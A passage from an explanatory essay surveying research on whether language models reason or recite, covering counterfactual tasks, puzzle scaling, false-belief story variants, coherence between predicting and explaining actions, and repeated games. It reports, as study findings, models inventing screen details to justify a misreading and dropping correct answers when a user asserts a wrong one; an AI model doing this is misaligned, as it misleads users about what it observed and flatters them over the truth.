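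Largely the same heads responded to the divergence in all three cases. Their effects correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.87 between beliefs and code. The signals were also partly interchangeable. Sahin and colleagues measured how the activity of 22 of these heads differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, then added that difference while the model read a story about beliefs. This shifted the model's answer as much as adding the difference measured from belief stories. Transfers in the other direction were weaker, and in Python programs the signal from belief stories had 36% of the effect of the programs' own signal.

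The researchers also removed the divergence signal just before the layers that fetch the answer. In false-belief stories, the fetching heads then attended more to the truck's current location than to the old one, so the signal seems to influence which location these heads attend to.

This is evidence against rote recall, because a model that had memorised the Sally and Anne story, or the way such stories usually go, would not be expected to use the same heads for Python lists. It does not rule out a more abstract template. In all the stories about beliefs and photographs, the outdated location was also the one mentioned first, so a head that signalled "first-mentioned place" would have given the same results. The Python programs allowed the two possibilities to be separated, and there the heads' activity followed whether `b` was out of date. Trott and colleagues designed their passages to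 exclude shortcuts like order of mention.

People seem to do this differently, because a region of the human brain, the right temporoparietal junction, responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialised mechanism in Qwen, but they were comparing tasks with the same simple structure, and they say their tests may have missed belief-specific parts. A general mechanism is not in itself a defect, since the inverse-planning program that inferred what Mia wanted also used an ordinary variable for her belief about the biscuits.

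A more important limitation is that one signal for "out of date" is enough only when a story contains one belief. If Alice and Bob have each missed a different event, the model must also track whose belief is out of date, and about what. Sahin and colleagues did not test such stories, beliefs that change more than once, or the altered stories on which many models fail. They also did not test whether the heads acquire their roles in pretraining or later, so the result does not show whether the narrow or the broad reading of the claim by Collins and colleagues is correct.

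*Language models use lookbacks to track beliefs*, an earlier paper by Prakash and colleagues, comes closer to the problem of tracking several characters. As Sahin and colleagues describe it, the model attaches an identifier to a stored piece of information, such as an object's state, and places a copy of the identifier at the later token where it will use that information. Attention heads then match the two copies and retrieve the information. Another signal, which depends on whether one character can observe another's actions, controls whether a change enters the first character's belief. The story in which Sally watches through the window requires a signal of this kind.

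## How reasoning holds up in unfamiliar situations

The network trained on random taxi rides had an accurate map of Manhattan but still failed to navigate after enough unusual turns. Its designers could identify the unusual turns because they had made the training data, but nobody can identify what is unusual for a language model trained on trillions of words. When such a model solves a problem, it may have worked out the answer, or its training data may have included the same problem or a very similar one.

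Researchers get around this by altering a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. The true-belief control does the same for the Sally and Anne story.

### Changing the problem

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 kinds of task in this way and called the results counterfactual tasks. One was adding two-digit numbers in base 9. The method is the one children learn at school, except that a column carries over at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 14 + 17 is 32 rather than the familiar 31, because 4 and 7 make one nine with two left over.

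When told to think step by step, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 98.2% on arithmetic in base 10 but 38.6% in base 9. It mostly understood the instruction to use base 9, since 90% of the time it could name the next number in that base. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9. Python counts the items of a list from 0, and when Wu and colleagues described an invented version that counts from 1, GPT-4's accuracy at predicting programs' output also fell, from 73.5% to 24.8%.

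A model that only recited would have scored close to zero in base 9, and one with a general method for addition should have scored about as well as in base 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist. Sixteen worked examples raised the base-9 score to 88.4%, so the model already had much of the ability but did not show it when given the plain question. Wu and colleagues expect that people could do the altered tasks with enough time, but they did not test any people.

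A year later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) did something similar with school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 word problems from a popular test into templates and filled each with 50 sets of new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, as one would expect if the originals had leaked into the training data. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o.

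Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small model, by more than 65%, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by a good deal. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were copying steps from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

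A milder reading is that the models take the small kiwis as a hint, as a pupil might, because nearly every number in a school problem matters. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares misleading remarks with neutral filler of the same length. Filler without a number had no measurable effect. When models reasoned step by step, filler with the same number as the misleading remark lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points, roughly half the drop caused by the remark itself. The extra length therefore does not explain the errors. The stray number causes some of them, and what the remark seems to imply causes the rest.

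Better models have largely overcome this weakness. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered 100 problems in seven ways and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, ignored irrelevant sentences that still caused GPT-4o mini to make mistakes. But all four models tested, none of them recent, were much worse at noticing changes that made a problem impossible than at ignoring changes that didn't matter. When a problem had an impossible premise (say, a baker who sells 40 of the 30 loaves she baked), they usually calculated an answer anyway.

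### Riddles with the trick taken out

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and an altered version of each, and gave each of 100 people a selection of them. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation because Monday is three days after Friday.

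| | Real riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

On the altered riddles, 91% of the models' errors came from finding a trick where there was none. Fascendini and colleagues measured how well each model remembered the originals by giving it the first 40% of a riddle and asking for the rest word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, which is very direct behavioural evidence of recall.

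The human participants mostly gave the plain answer, even though they were also asked "How is this possible?", which can invite people to look for a trick. A more serious limitation is that all nine models answered without extended reasoning. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers usually reflected that the trick had been removed.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook probability problems and 59% on 20 problems with counterintuitive answers. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking had the best score on the counterintuitive set, 84%. Those problems mislead people too, so the gap between the two averages does not by itself show that the models were reciting memorized answers.

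One of the 20 problems, an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, is more revealing. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it. The contestant should switch, because the remaining door has the car two times out of three. In the altered version, two doors hide sheep, and the contestant wants one particular "golden" sheep, which the host cannot tell from the ordinary one. The host opens a door with a sheep behind it, choosing at random if two are available, and it turns out to be the ordinary sheep.

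If the contestant's own door hides the golden sheep, the host had to show the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host would have shown the ordinary one only half the time. If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host could not have shown it at all. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{golden}\mid\text{ordinary shown})=\frac{1\times\frac13}{1\times\frac13+\frac12\times\frac13+0\times\frac13}=\frac23$$

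so the contestant should stay. Several models said "switch".

Avena and colleagues also disguised classic paradoxes without changing how they work, and the models' scores fell by more than 20% on average. Some of the stronger models still recognised the originals, so the drop is only a rough guide to how much the models relied on memory.

The problem also persists in other tests, but it varies a great deal between models. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that all eleven models it tested sometimes recited the solution to a familiar puzzle after a small change to the puzzle had made that solution wrong. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from a mathematics competition in 13 ways. All the models coped fairly well with changes of wording. When the text itself was scrambled or re-encoded, most closed models held up, while open-weight ones did much worse, some scoring zero. Claude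 Opus 4.6 was an exception among the closed models, losing 52% of its accuracy on average. Like the ciphers that McCoy and colleagues used, scrambled and re-encoded problems partly test whether a model can read the problem at all.

### The Tower of Hanoi and the length of an answer

Another way to test models beyond their training data is to make a puzzle bigger while keeping its rules the same. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple that became one of the most debated on reasoning models, did this with four puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river.

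Apple researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On small puzzles, the direct models did as well or better while generating far less text. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The researchers concluded that the extra reasoning delays this failure but doesn't remove the underlying limitation.

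*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that soon followed, objected that the scoring did not distinguish failing to reason from failing to write out every move. (One of its authors credited Claude Opus, a language model, with most of the writing.) The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. At ten tokens a move, the fifteen-disk solution would take more than 300,000 tokens, and a model can write only a limited amount in one answer.

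It also objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three, the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people, so no model could have solved those cases.

Longer solutions would be more likely to contain a mistake even without a limit on output. If a model knows the method perfectly and gets each move right with probability 0.999, its chance of writing out all $2^n-1$ moves correctly is $0.999^{\,2^n-1}$.

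| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Accuracy can appear to collapse suddenly on a graph even when the model is equally good at every move. Such a collapse is therefore weak evidence that reasoning has broken down at some level of difficulty.

The *Comment* suggests accepting other forms of answer, so that a model could show that it understands the method without carrying it out. For example, a model could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. That would be fairer, but it would mostly test memory, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorized. Listing the moves mostly tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure without mistakes, so neither side had a good test of whether reasoning depends on resemblance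 to the training data.

### Right once and right every time

Small error rates also add up on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a single answer is right and how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

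| Model | One answer | All 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five average 86% on the stricter score. Kelly and colleagues interpret this as the best models usually having the ability but often failing to use it consistently, because in every family each of those models got at least one of the 16 answers right. But one right answer in 16 is a very low bar, and the explanation doesn't fit the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right about 70% of the time, but it does so 92% of the time. Its mistakes are concentrated in about 2% of the questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time, and this suggests real gaps in its ability.

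Different models also fail on the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered that variant wrongly in 78 of 108 tries, but gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three variants combined. The variants were meant to be equally hard, so this gap shows a lack of robustness.

Human testers, working alone without tools, got 91% of the original questions right on one try, which is lower than the top five models scored. They were not asked to answer each question 16 times, so the 86% does not show that models do worse than people. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so the set is not a fair sample of everyday questions.

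Most of the remaining errors are in visual perception, which accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning hardly helps with them. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people answer reliably, also finds consistent weaknesses in visual perception. In only 8% of the wrong answers, a model answered the familiar version of a question that had been changed, or accepted a false premise. Models in late 2026 still show the habit that *The Riddle Riddle* exposed, but it is now a minor cause of error on this test.

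Misreadings and habitual assumptions can also combine. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive versions of the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. The researchers read the full reasoning behind 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models, Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen3.8. Each failure began with a single wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. In 74% of them, the model then reported a detail that was not on the screen but made its belief seem to fit. In 66%, it relied on an assumption about how such puzzles usually work. These cases show that a model can use a long chain of thought to defend a mistake, but because the researchers looked only at failures, we can't tell how often reasoning corrects a misreading.

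### A problem that nobody had solved

All of these tasks are easy for people, or at least short, unlike proving the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, in 1859, and generations of mathematicians failed to prove it. It was proved with AI in November 2026. Kelly and colleagues cite a version of the proof, dated 20 November, among their examples of what AI can now do. That version is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument.

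The question had gone unsolved for more than 160 years, so the training data contained no proof for the model to remember. That rules out the simplest form of the imitation view, on which a model succeeds only when it has seen something close to the solution. The training data did contain a great many mathematical techniques, and the work lay in combining them. But mathematicians also find proofs by combining known methods, so it is hard to see why doing so here would not count as reasoning.

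This counts against the broad reading of the claim by Collins and colleagues, at least for mathematics, but leaves the narrow reading open.

The proof also does not tell us how reliable the same models are when nothing checks their answers. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a hundred. If a program can recognise a correct proof, the model can keep trying, and its chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

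$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

which comes to 99.3% for 500 attempts. The checker throws away the other attempts, and nobody is misled by them. Without a checker, someone who asks once gets a correct proof 1% of the time, and someone who asks 500 times has a pile of arguments and no quick way to tell which are sound. The same model looks brilliant or useless depending on what surrounds it. A solved open problem is a "right at least once" result, while a person who relies on a model for advice needs it to be right every time.

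Keller and Eisenmann describe the progress of language models as a step change on text-based problems that can be verified automatically, but add that what this reveals about the models' cognition is still disputed. Training with verifiable rewards also works best on such problems, so one would expect models to do much better on them than on open-ended tasks.

Avena and colleagues show how easily a model can be misled when the right answer is provable but nothing in the conversation proves it. They gave models probability problems, each accompanied by a wrong answer presented as the user's own opinion and a justification written by another model. Accuracy fell for every model, by 34% on average, and step-by-step reasoning did not clearly protect against the drop.

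A system can sometimes check its own reasoning, for instance by writing a simulator of the situation and comparing the simulator's predictions with what happens. Other people's thoughts are harder to check because nobody can observe them directly. In a story about what Sally believes, experimenters can score a model's answer only because they decided what she saw.

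## Tests of false belief and what happens when they are changed

Experimenters can change what Sally sees in the story and know how the correct answer should change. Since 2023 they have tried this on various language models, and several times a model that passed the original story has failed the altered one.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski tested 11 models on 40 false-belief tasks. Keller and Eisenmann explain that a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote the stories by hand so that no model could have memorised them. Each task had true-belief controls and reversed versions. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026) reports that the oldest models solved none of the tasks, GPT-3.5 and a late version of GPT-3 solved about 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

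Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of better language skills, which is the prediction view applied to minds. His GPT-4 result is relevant to the narrow reading of Collins and colleagues' claim because GPT-4 came out before the first reasoning models.

In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman replied to Kosinski by changing standard false-belief stories. In one story, a person sees a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original stories but failed to notice when changes like this one removed the false belief. Ullman concluded that its right answers probably came from patterns in the wording. This is good evidence about GPT-3.5, but that model had solved only a fifth of Kosinski's tasks.

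In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave people and three models a wider set of tests. According to Babarczy and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 did as well as people or better on many of them. It was weaker at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. Llama 2 70B, otherwise the weaker model, seemed to do better there, but follow-up tests suggested that it tended to assume that people don't know things. The speaker in a faux pas never knows the remark is hurtful, so assuming this always gives the right answer, as always naming Sally's basket does in the Sally-Anne test.

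Changing stories by hand is slow, and published stories can end up in training data. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) therefore automates the work. Its program, ExploreToM, uses a search algorithm to build stories and questions that a model is likely to get wrong. On these stories, GPT-4o's accuracy fell as low as 9%. Because the program selected for difficulty, that figure is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary stories, but it does show that such failures are easy to find.

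The paper identifies poor state tracking as one cause, since a model that has lost track of where things are cannot work out who is wrong about them. It also disputes the prediction view's premise that ordinary text gives a network plenty of reason to model minds. It argues that children grow up in social situations that reward theory of mind, whereas text that requires it is probably rare. Training on the generated stories raised scores on established tests by up to 29 percentage points, so the models had evidently not learned all they could from their earlier training text.

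### The flower on the suitcase

For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), Ian de Haan and two colleagues at Leiden University wrote new stories based on the same changes, because Ullman's own examples had been public for three years. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini, as well as Claude with and without its reasoning mode.

All the models passed the classic first-order story, and only Grok-3-mini lost marks on the second-order one. They also did well on most of the changed stories, including one in which a friend has told Jake to ignore the label on a shoe box and another in which Jake cannot read the road sign he is looking at. Nearly every model failed on two of the changes. The table gives the share of available marks, with two questions per story.

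| Model | Five other changed stories | Flower in an aquarium | Flower on a suitcase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude, reasoning off | 70% | 0% | 0% |

In the story in the last column, Adu and Lin are in a room with a flower, a suitcase and a chest. Adu puts the flower *on* the chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it onto the suitcase and leaves. Adu comes back into the room. The questions are where he will look for the flower and where he thinks it is.

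Lin put the flower on top of the suitcase, in plain view. Adu missed the move, but he can see the flower as soon as he walks in, so de Haan and colleagues expected the answer to be the suitcase. If Lin had put the flower inside the suitcase, this would be the Sally and Anne story, and the right answer would be the chest.

Claude's reasoning summary lists the events in order: Adu puts the flower on the chest and leaves, Lin moves it, Lin leaves, and Adu returns from school. It omits the most important detail, that Adu enters the room. Claude then reasons that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, calls the story "a classic false belief task", and answers that he will look on the chest. Only the answer is wrong, and it would be right if Adu were still in the corridor.

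The item's wording is a weakness because it encourages the classic answer. The story ends by stating, correctly, that Adu doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away, and "will look for" suggests that he hasn't found the flower yet. Some people might also answer "chest", but de Haan and colleagues did not test any people. The second question, which asks where Adu *thinks* the flower is, is less open to this objection, and every model failed it too. Still, the finding that models fail two kinds of change is based on two stories and four questions.

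### Why the models missed it

De Haan and colleagues think that people solve these stories by picturing the room, and that models can't. Someone who imagines the scene sees the flower on the suitcase at once, while a system that works from words has to infer in several steps that the flower is visible. Keller and Eisenmann make a similar point about Ullman's transparent bag, noting that language models have never seen one.

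The other explanation is over-learning, in which a model was trained on so many versions of the Sally and Anne story that it gives the usual answer whenever someone puts an object down, leaves and comes back. Claude's remark about a classic task suggests this, as do results on a reworded set of Sally-and-Anne stories, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce from a 2025 paper by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues. OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model whose thinking time users can adjust.

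| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more thinking, o3-mini moved a long way towards always giving the classic answer, and its average did not improve at all. At high effort it was wrong about most characters whose beliefs were true. (More effort did not do this to every model; o1's true-belief score rose from 37% to 49%.)

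A failure to picture the scene doesn't explain these numbers well, because the same model handled the false-belief versions of such stories almost perfectly. But over-learning alone doesn't explain the Leiden results either. In another of the changed stories, Lin phones Adu at school to say that he is going to move the flower. All four models with reasoning got full marks on it, even though the rest of the plot is the classic one. They also did well on a test with a see-through shoe box and a misleading label, where the text adds that "you can see what is inside".

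Both of those stories state the fact that breaks the classic pattern, while the two that the models failed leave the reader to infer it. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) found the same dependence in earlier models, which did significantly better on Ullman's changed stories when the text spelled out inferences that people usually make without help. The most likely explanation is that models fall back on the familiar plot unless the text states a reason not to. A model could find an unstated reason by picturing the room, but it could also do so by applying the verbal rule that people see what is on top of a suitcase.

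A small experiment could separate the explanations. Suppose Adu walks into a room he has never seen, where a flower lies on a suitcase, and the model is asked where he thinks the flower is. This story doesn't resemble the Sally and Anne story, so a model that answers incorrectly has trouble working out what people can see. If it answers correctly but still fails the original, it has the knowledge but doesn't use it when the plot is familiar.

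Some evidence suggests that models have knowledge they don't use. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Claude, run without reasoning, answered that Jake would believe the label because it would override his memory. When the experimenters asked why, Claude retracted this and correctly explained that Jake had just put the toys there. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning training mainly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. Sahin and colleagues found attention heads in an older open model that track whether a belief no longer matches reality, which a model wouldn't need to do just to recite a plot.

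### Predicting an action and explaining it

Passing a test, even a changed one, does not show whether a model's answers come from a single understanding of how people work. For example, Babarczy and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched people, even in the hardest conditions, on an adapted version of the Strange Stories, a test about characters' beliefs, intentions and emotions. But the same model did very poorly on some of ExploreToM's stories.

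Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They argue that a theory of mind is a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions. Someone who has one can use it both to predict what a person will do and to infer from their actions what they were thinking. These predictions and inferences must be consistent with each other but need not match human judgement, so an AI model with a non-human theory of mind could still pass.

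In their first test scenario, John is in a room, next to a closed box and about fifty steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. John's beliefs about what each contains may be wrong, and he likes one fruit or both. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and recorded the probability it assigned to John choosing each container.

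Suppose John believes that the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples, and a system gives these probabilities that he will walk to the basket:

- 0.90 if he likes only apples
- 0.08 if he likes both
- 0.02 if he likes only oranges

Now someone tells the system that John walked to the basket, and asks what he likes. If the three possibilities were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule leaves it no choice:

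$$P(\text{only apples}\mid\text{basket})=\frac{0.90}{0.90+0.08+0.02}=0.90$$

This is Baker and colleagues' inverse planning, but with the system's own predictions instead of a planner. If the system answers that John probably likes both fruits, it must be using something other than its predictions to explain what he did.

GPT-4o predicted John's actions quite well. Its choices agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning that combined beliefs, desires and distance. The test is fairly easy, since the box is the right answer 85% of the time, but GPT-4o did better than it would have by always choosing the box.

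In *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, an earlier version of the work, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that when GPT-4o worked backward from John's action to his beliefs or desires, its inferences showed no positive correlation with those implied by its own predictions. They also tried a looser check, which required only that the inferred beliefs or desires would lead GPT-4o to predict the action John took.

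Both checks also used a second scenario, a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. The early film corresponds to the box and the late one to the basket. Here GPT-4o's inferences about desires did correlate with its predictions (0.57), but its inferences about beliefs did not (0.03). On the looser check, it was consistent 81% to 89% of the time.

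Muchovej and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated is too strong for the film festival scenario. GPT-4o passed the looser check much more often than random guessing would, though less often than a system with one causal model, which should come close to 100%. Random guesses would pass about half the time because there are two possible actions, and any guess about a person's mind fits only one of them.

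They also compared GPT-4o's answers across the two scenarios. If GPT-4o applied one general theory to both, its answers about fruit should predict its answers about films.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between fruit and films |
|---|---|
| What the person will do | 0.48 |
| What the person believes | 0.78 |
| What the person likes | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and likes together | 0.39 |

The low figures are hard to interpret because the scenarios are less alike than they look. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a box that holds both, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of an action romance, and might sensibly wait for the later film. Some of the difference between GPT-4o's answers may reflect good judgement. The mismatch within each scenario is better evidence that GPT-4o had no single causal model, because it doesn't depend on the scenarios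 being alike.

All of these results come from one version of GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, so the researchers could not test models such as Claude 3.5, which did not provide them. They expect other language models to perform similarly, and cite the taxi study by Vafa and colleagues as evidence that such networks struggle to recover causal models. But one of the taxi networks contained an accurate map, so this expectation needs to be tested directly. A reasoning model might well do better, since it could write out its prediction for each possible desire before answering.

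### Testing more abilities, and asking for every belief

False belief is a small part of theory of mind, and a model may be strong in one part and weak in another. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions based on 46 kinds of psychological task. The Llama 2 models from 2023 answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best models from late 2025 answered more than 80% correctly.

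The tasks models do best on are not the ones children master first. Young children learn early that a person who has looked at something knows about it, and only later that people can hide their feelings. But GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden feelings and 62% on the link between seeing and knowing. A reader also needs that link to realise that Adu knows where the flower is, so the Leiden result may hold beyond its two stories.

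Models did worst on tasks about what another person can see from where they stand. The median score was about 20%, below the 25% that guessing would give with four options per question. This suggests that something in these questions leads models to a particular wrong answer. Tong and colleagues take the pattern to mean that models imitate theory of mind from language and lack the grounding in perception that people have.

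A simpler explanation is possible because the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. People also usually need a moment to work out what is visible from the other side of a table. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the questions, which people then checked, so its own scores may be somewhat inflated.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) has a model read a short story and list what every character believes, including what they believe about each other, instead of answering a single question. If Bob leaves the room and Alice then moves a ball from a box to a basket, Bob still thinks the ball is in the box, and he thinks Alice believes this too. A model can correctly answer that Bob will look in the box and still be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes.

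They compare the model's list with a reference list and combine two numbers, the share of the model's beliefs that match the reference (precision, $P$) and the share of the reference that the model found (recall, $R$):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at listing characters' beliefs, with 62%, and answered 81% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. A model would also score 62% if 80% of its list were right but the list covered only half of the reference. Gemma-3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last of nine models at answering questions, so the two tests measure different things. Some models answered every question about a story correctly and still listed an absent character as knowing what had happened.

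The 62% score means little by itself, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 judged the matches. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 as the judge raised scores by 14 to 19 points. A poor list also doesn't prove that a model lacks the beliefs missing from it, since people who understand a story perfectly would probably leave some out too.

On this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78% on plain facts of the story and 53% on what characters believed about those facts. It did no worse on characters' beliefs about other characters' beliefs, scoring 55%. The difficulty seems to be in the first step, working out who knows what happened. When models had to label each belief as private, shared or public, they were right only 56% to 75% of the time, and always giving the most common label would have scored 50%.

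The newest models in these studies date from late 2025. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes frontier models as matching people on many theory-of-mind tests but failing when the format is changed in simple ways. By then, models had become much better at noticing changes to other kinds of familiar questions. They may now also answer the question about Adu's flower correctly, but tests that don't involve beliefs can't show whether they do.

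## Whether models act on what they infer about others

In false-belief tests, a model answers questions about people it isn't interacting with. Suppose Sally's marble has been moved from a basket to a box without her knowing. If a person tells us that Sally will look in the basket, we can assume they would also know to tell her about the box if they wanted to help. A language model might give the same answer and then talk to Sally as though she already knew the marble had been moved.

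Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to theirs over the course of an interaction. They argue that most benchmarks for language models measure only the literal kind, because researchers copied them from tests for people. Measuring only this ability does little harm with people, since someone who can predict what others will do normally acts on the prediction. Riemer and colleagues tested whether language models do too.

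### A partner who always plays Rock

In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The measure is regret, the average number of points per round by which the model falls short of the best possible play:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r^{*}_t-r_t\right)$$

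Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $r_t$ is the model's points in round $t$, and $r^{*}_t$ is the points of a perfect player. Against a partner who always plays Rock, a perfect player chooses Paper and earns 1 point a round. A player who chooses at random earns 0 on average, so their regret is 1.

The researchers also asked each model to predict the partner's next move, and calculated what the model's regret would have been if it had always played the best reply to its prediction.

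| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that keeps a table of past rounds | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 32B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted almost all of its opponent's moves but played about as badly as a random player. Spreading moves evenly is safe against an opponent trying to outguess you, but it makes no sense against one who never changes.

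The reasoning model had the opposite problem. It won nearly every round but mispredicted its partner's next move more than a third of the time when asked, so a benchmark that scored only predictions would have ranked it last of the four. It was also less reliable with partners that react. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains in the short run by betraying a partner who cooperates, but a tit-for-tat partner betrays the player in the next round. The reasoning model predicted 89% of such a partner's moves and still had a regret of 4.8 points a round, against 0.25 for the simple program.

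That program is also the biggest problem for the argument, because it does very well without representing what a partner wants or believes. A model can therefore pass this test without any grasp of other minds. It can also fail because it plays badly. Llama 3 70B did worse than the program even when the researchers told it the move its partner was about to make. Its regret was then 0.24, although it had nothing left to infer and only had to choose the move that beat its partner's.

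Riemer and colleagues reply that an ability should be defined by the problem it solves, whatever the method. That definition makes sense for someone deciding whether to let a model act on their behalf, but it is less useful for deciding whether a network reasons about minds. Deciding that would require testing the network with a partner whose moves depend on hidden beliefs or wishes. The objection does not undermine their main finding that a model that scores well at predicting someone's behaviour will not necessarily respond to it sensibly.

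Prompting a model to make a prediction before it acts helps in some cases. *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 took turns with a partner who had different preferences, as people do, only when prompted to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. When Riemer and colleagues gave Mixtral its own predictions in Rock, Paper, Scissors, its regret was 0.64, no better than without them.

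### Mary and the mouldy crisps

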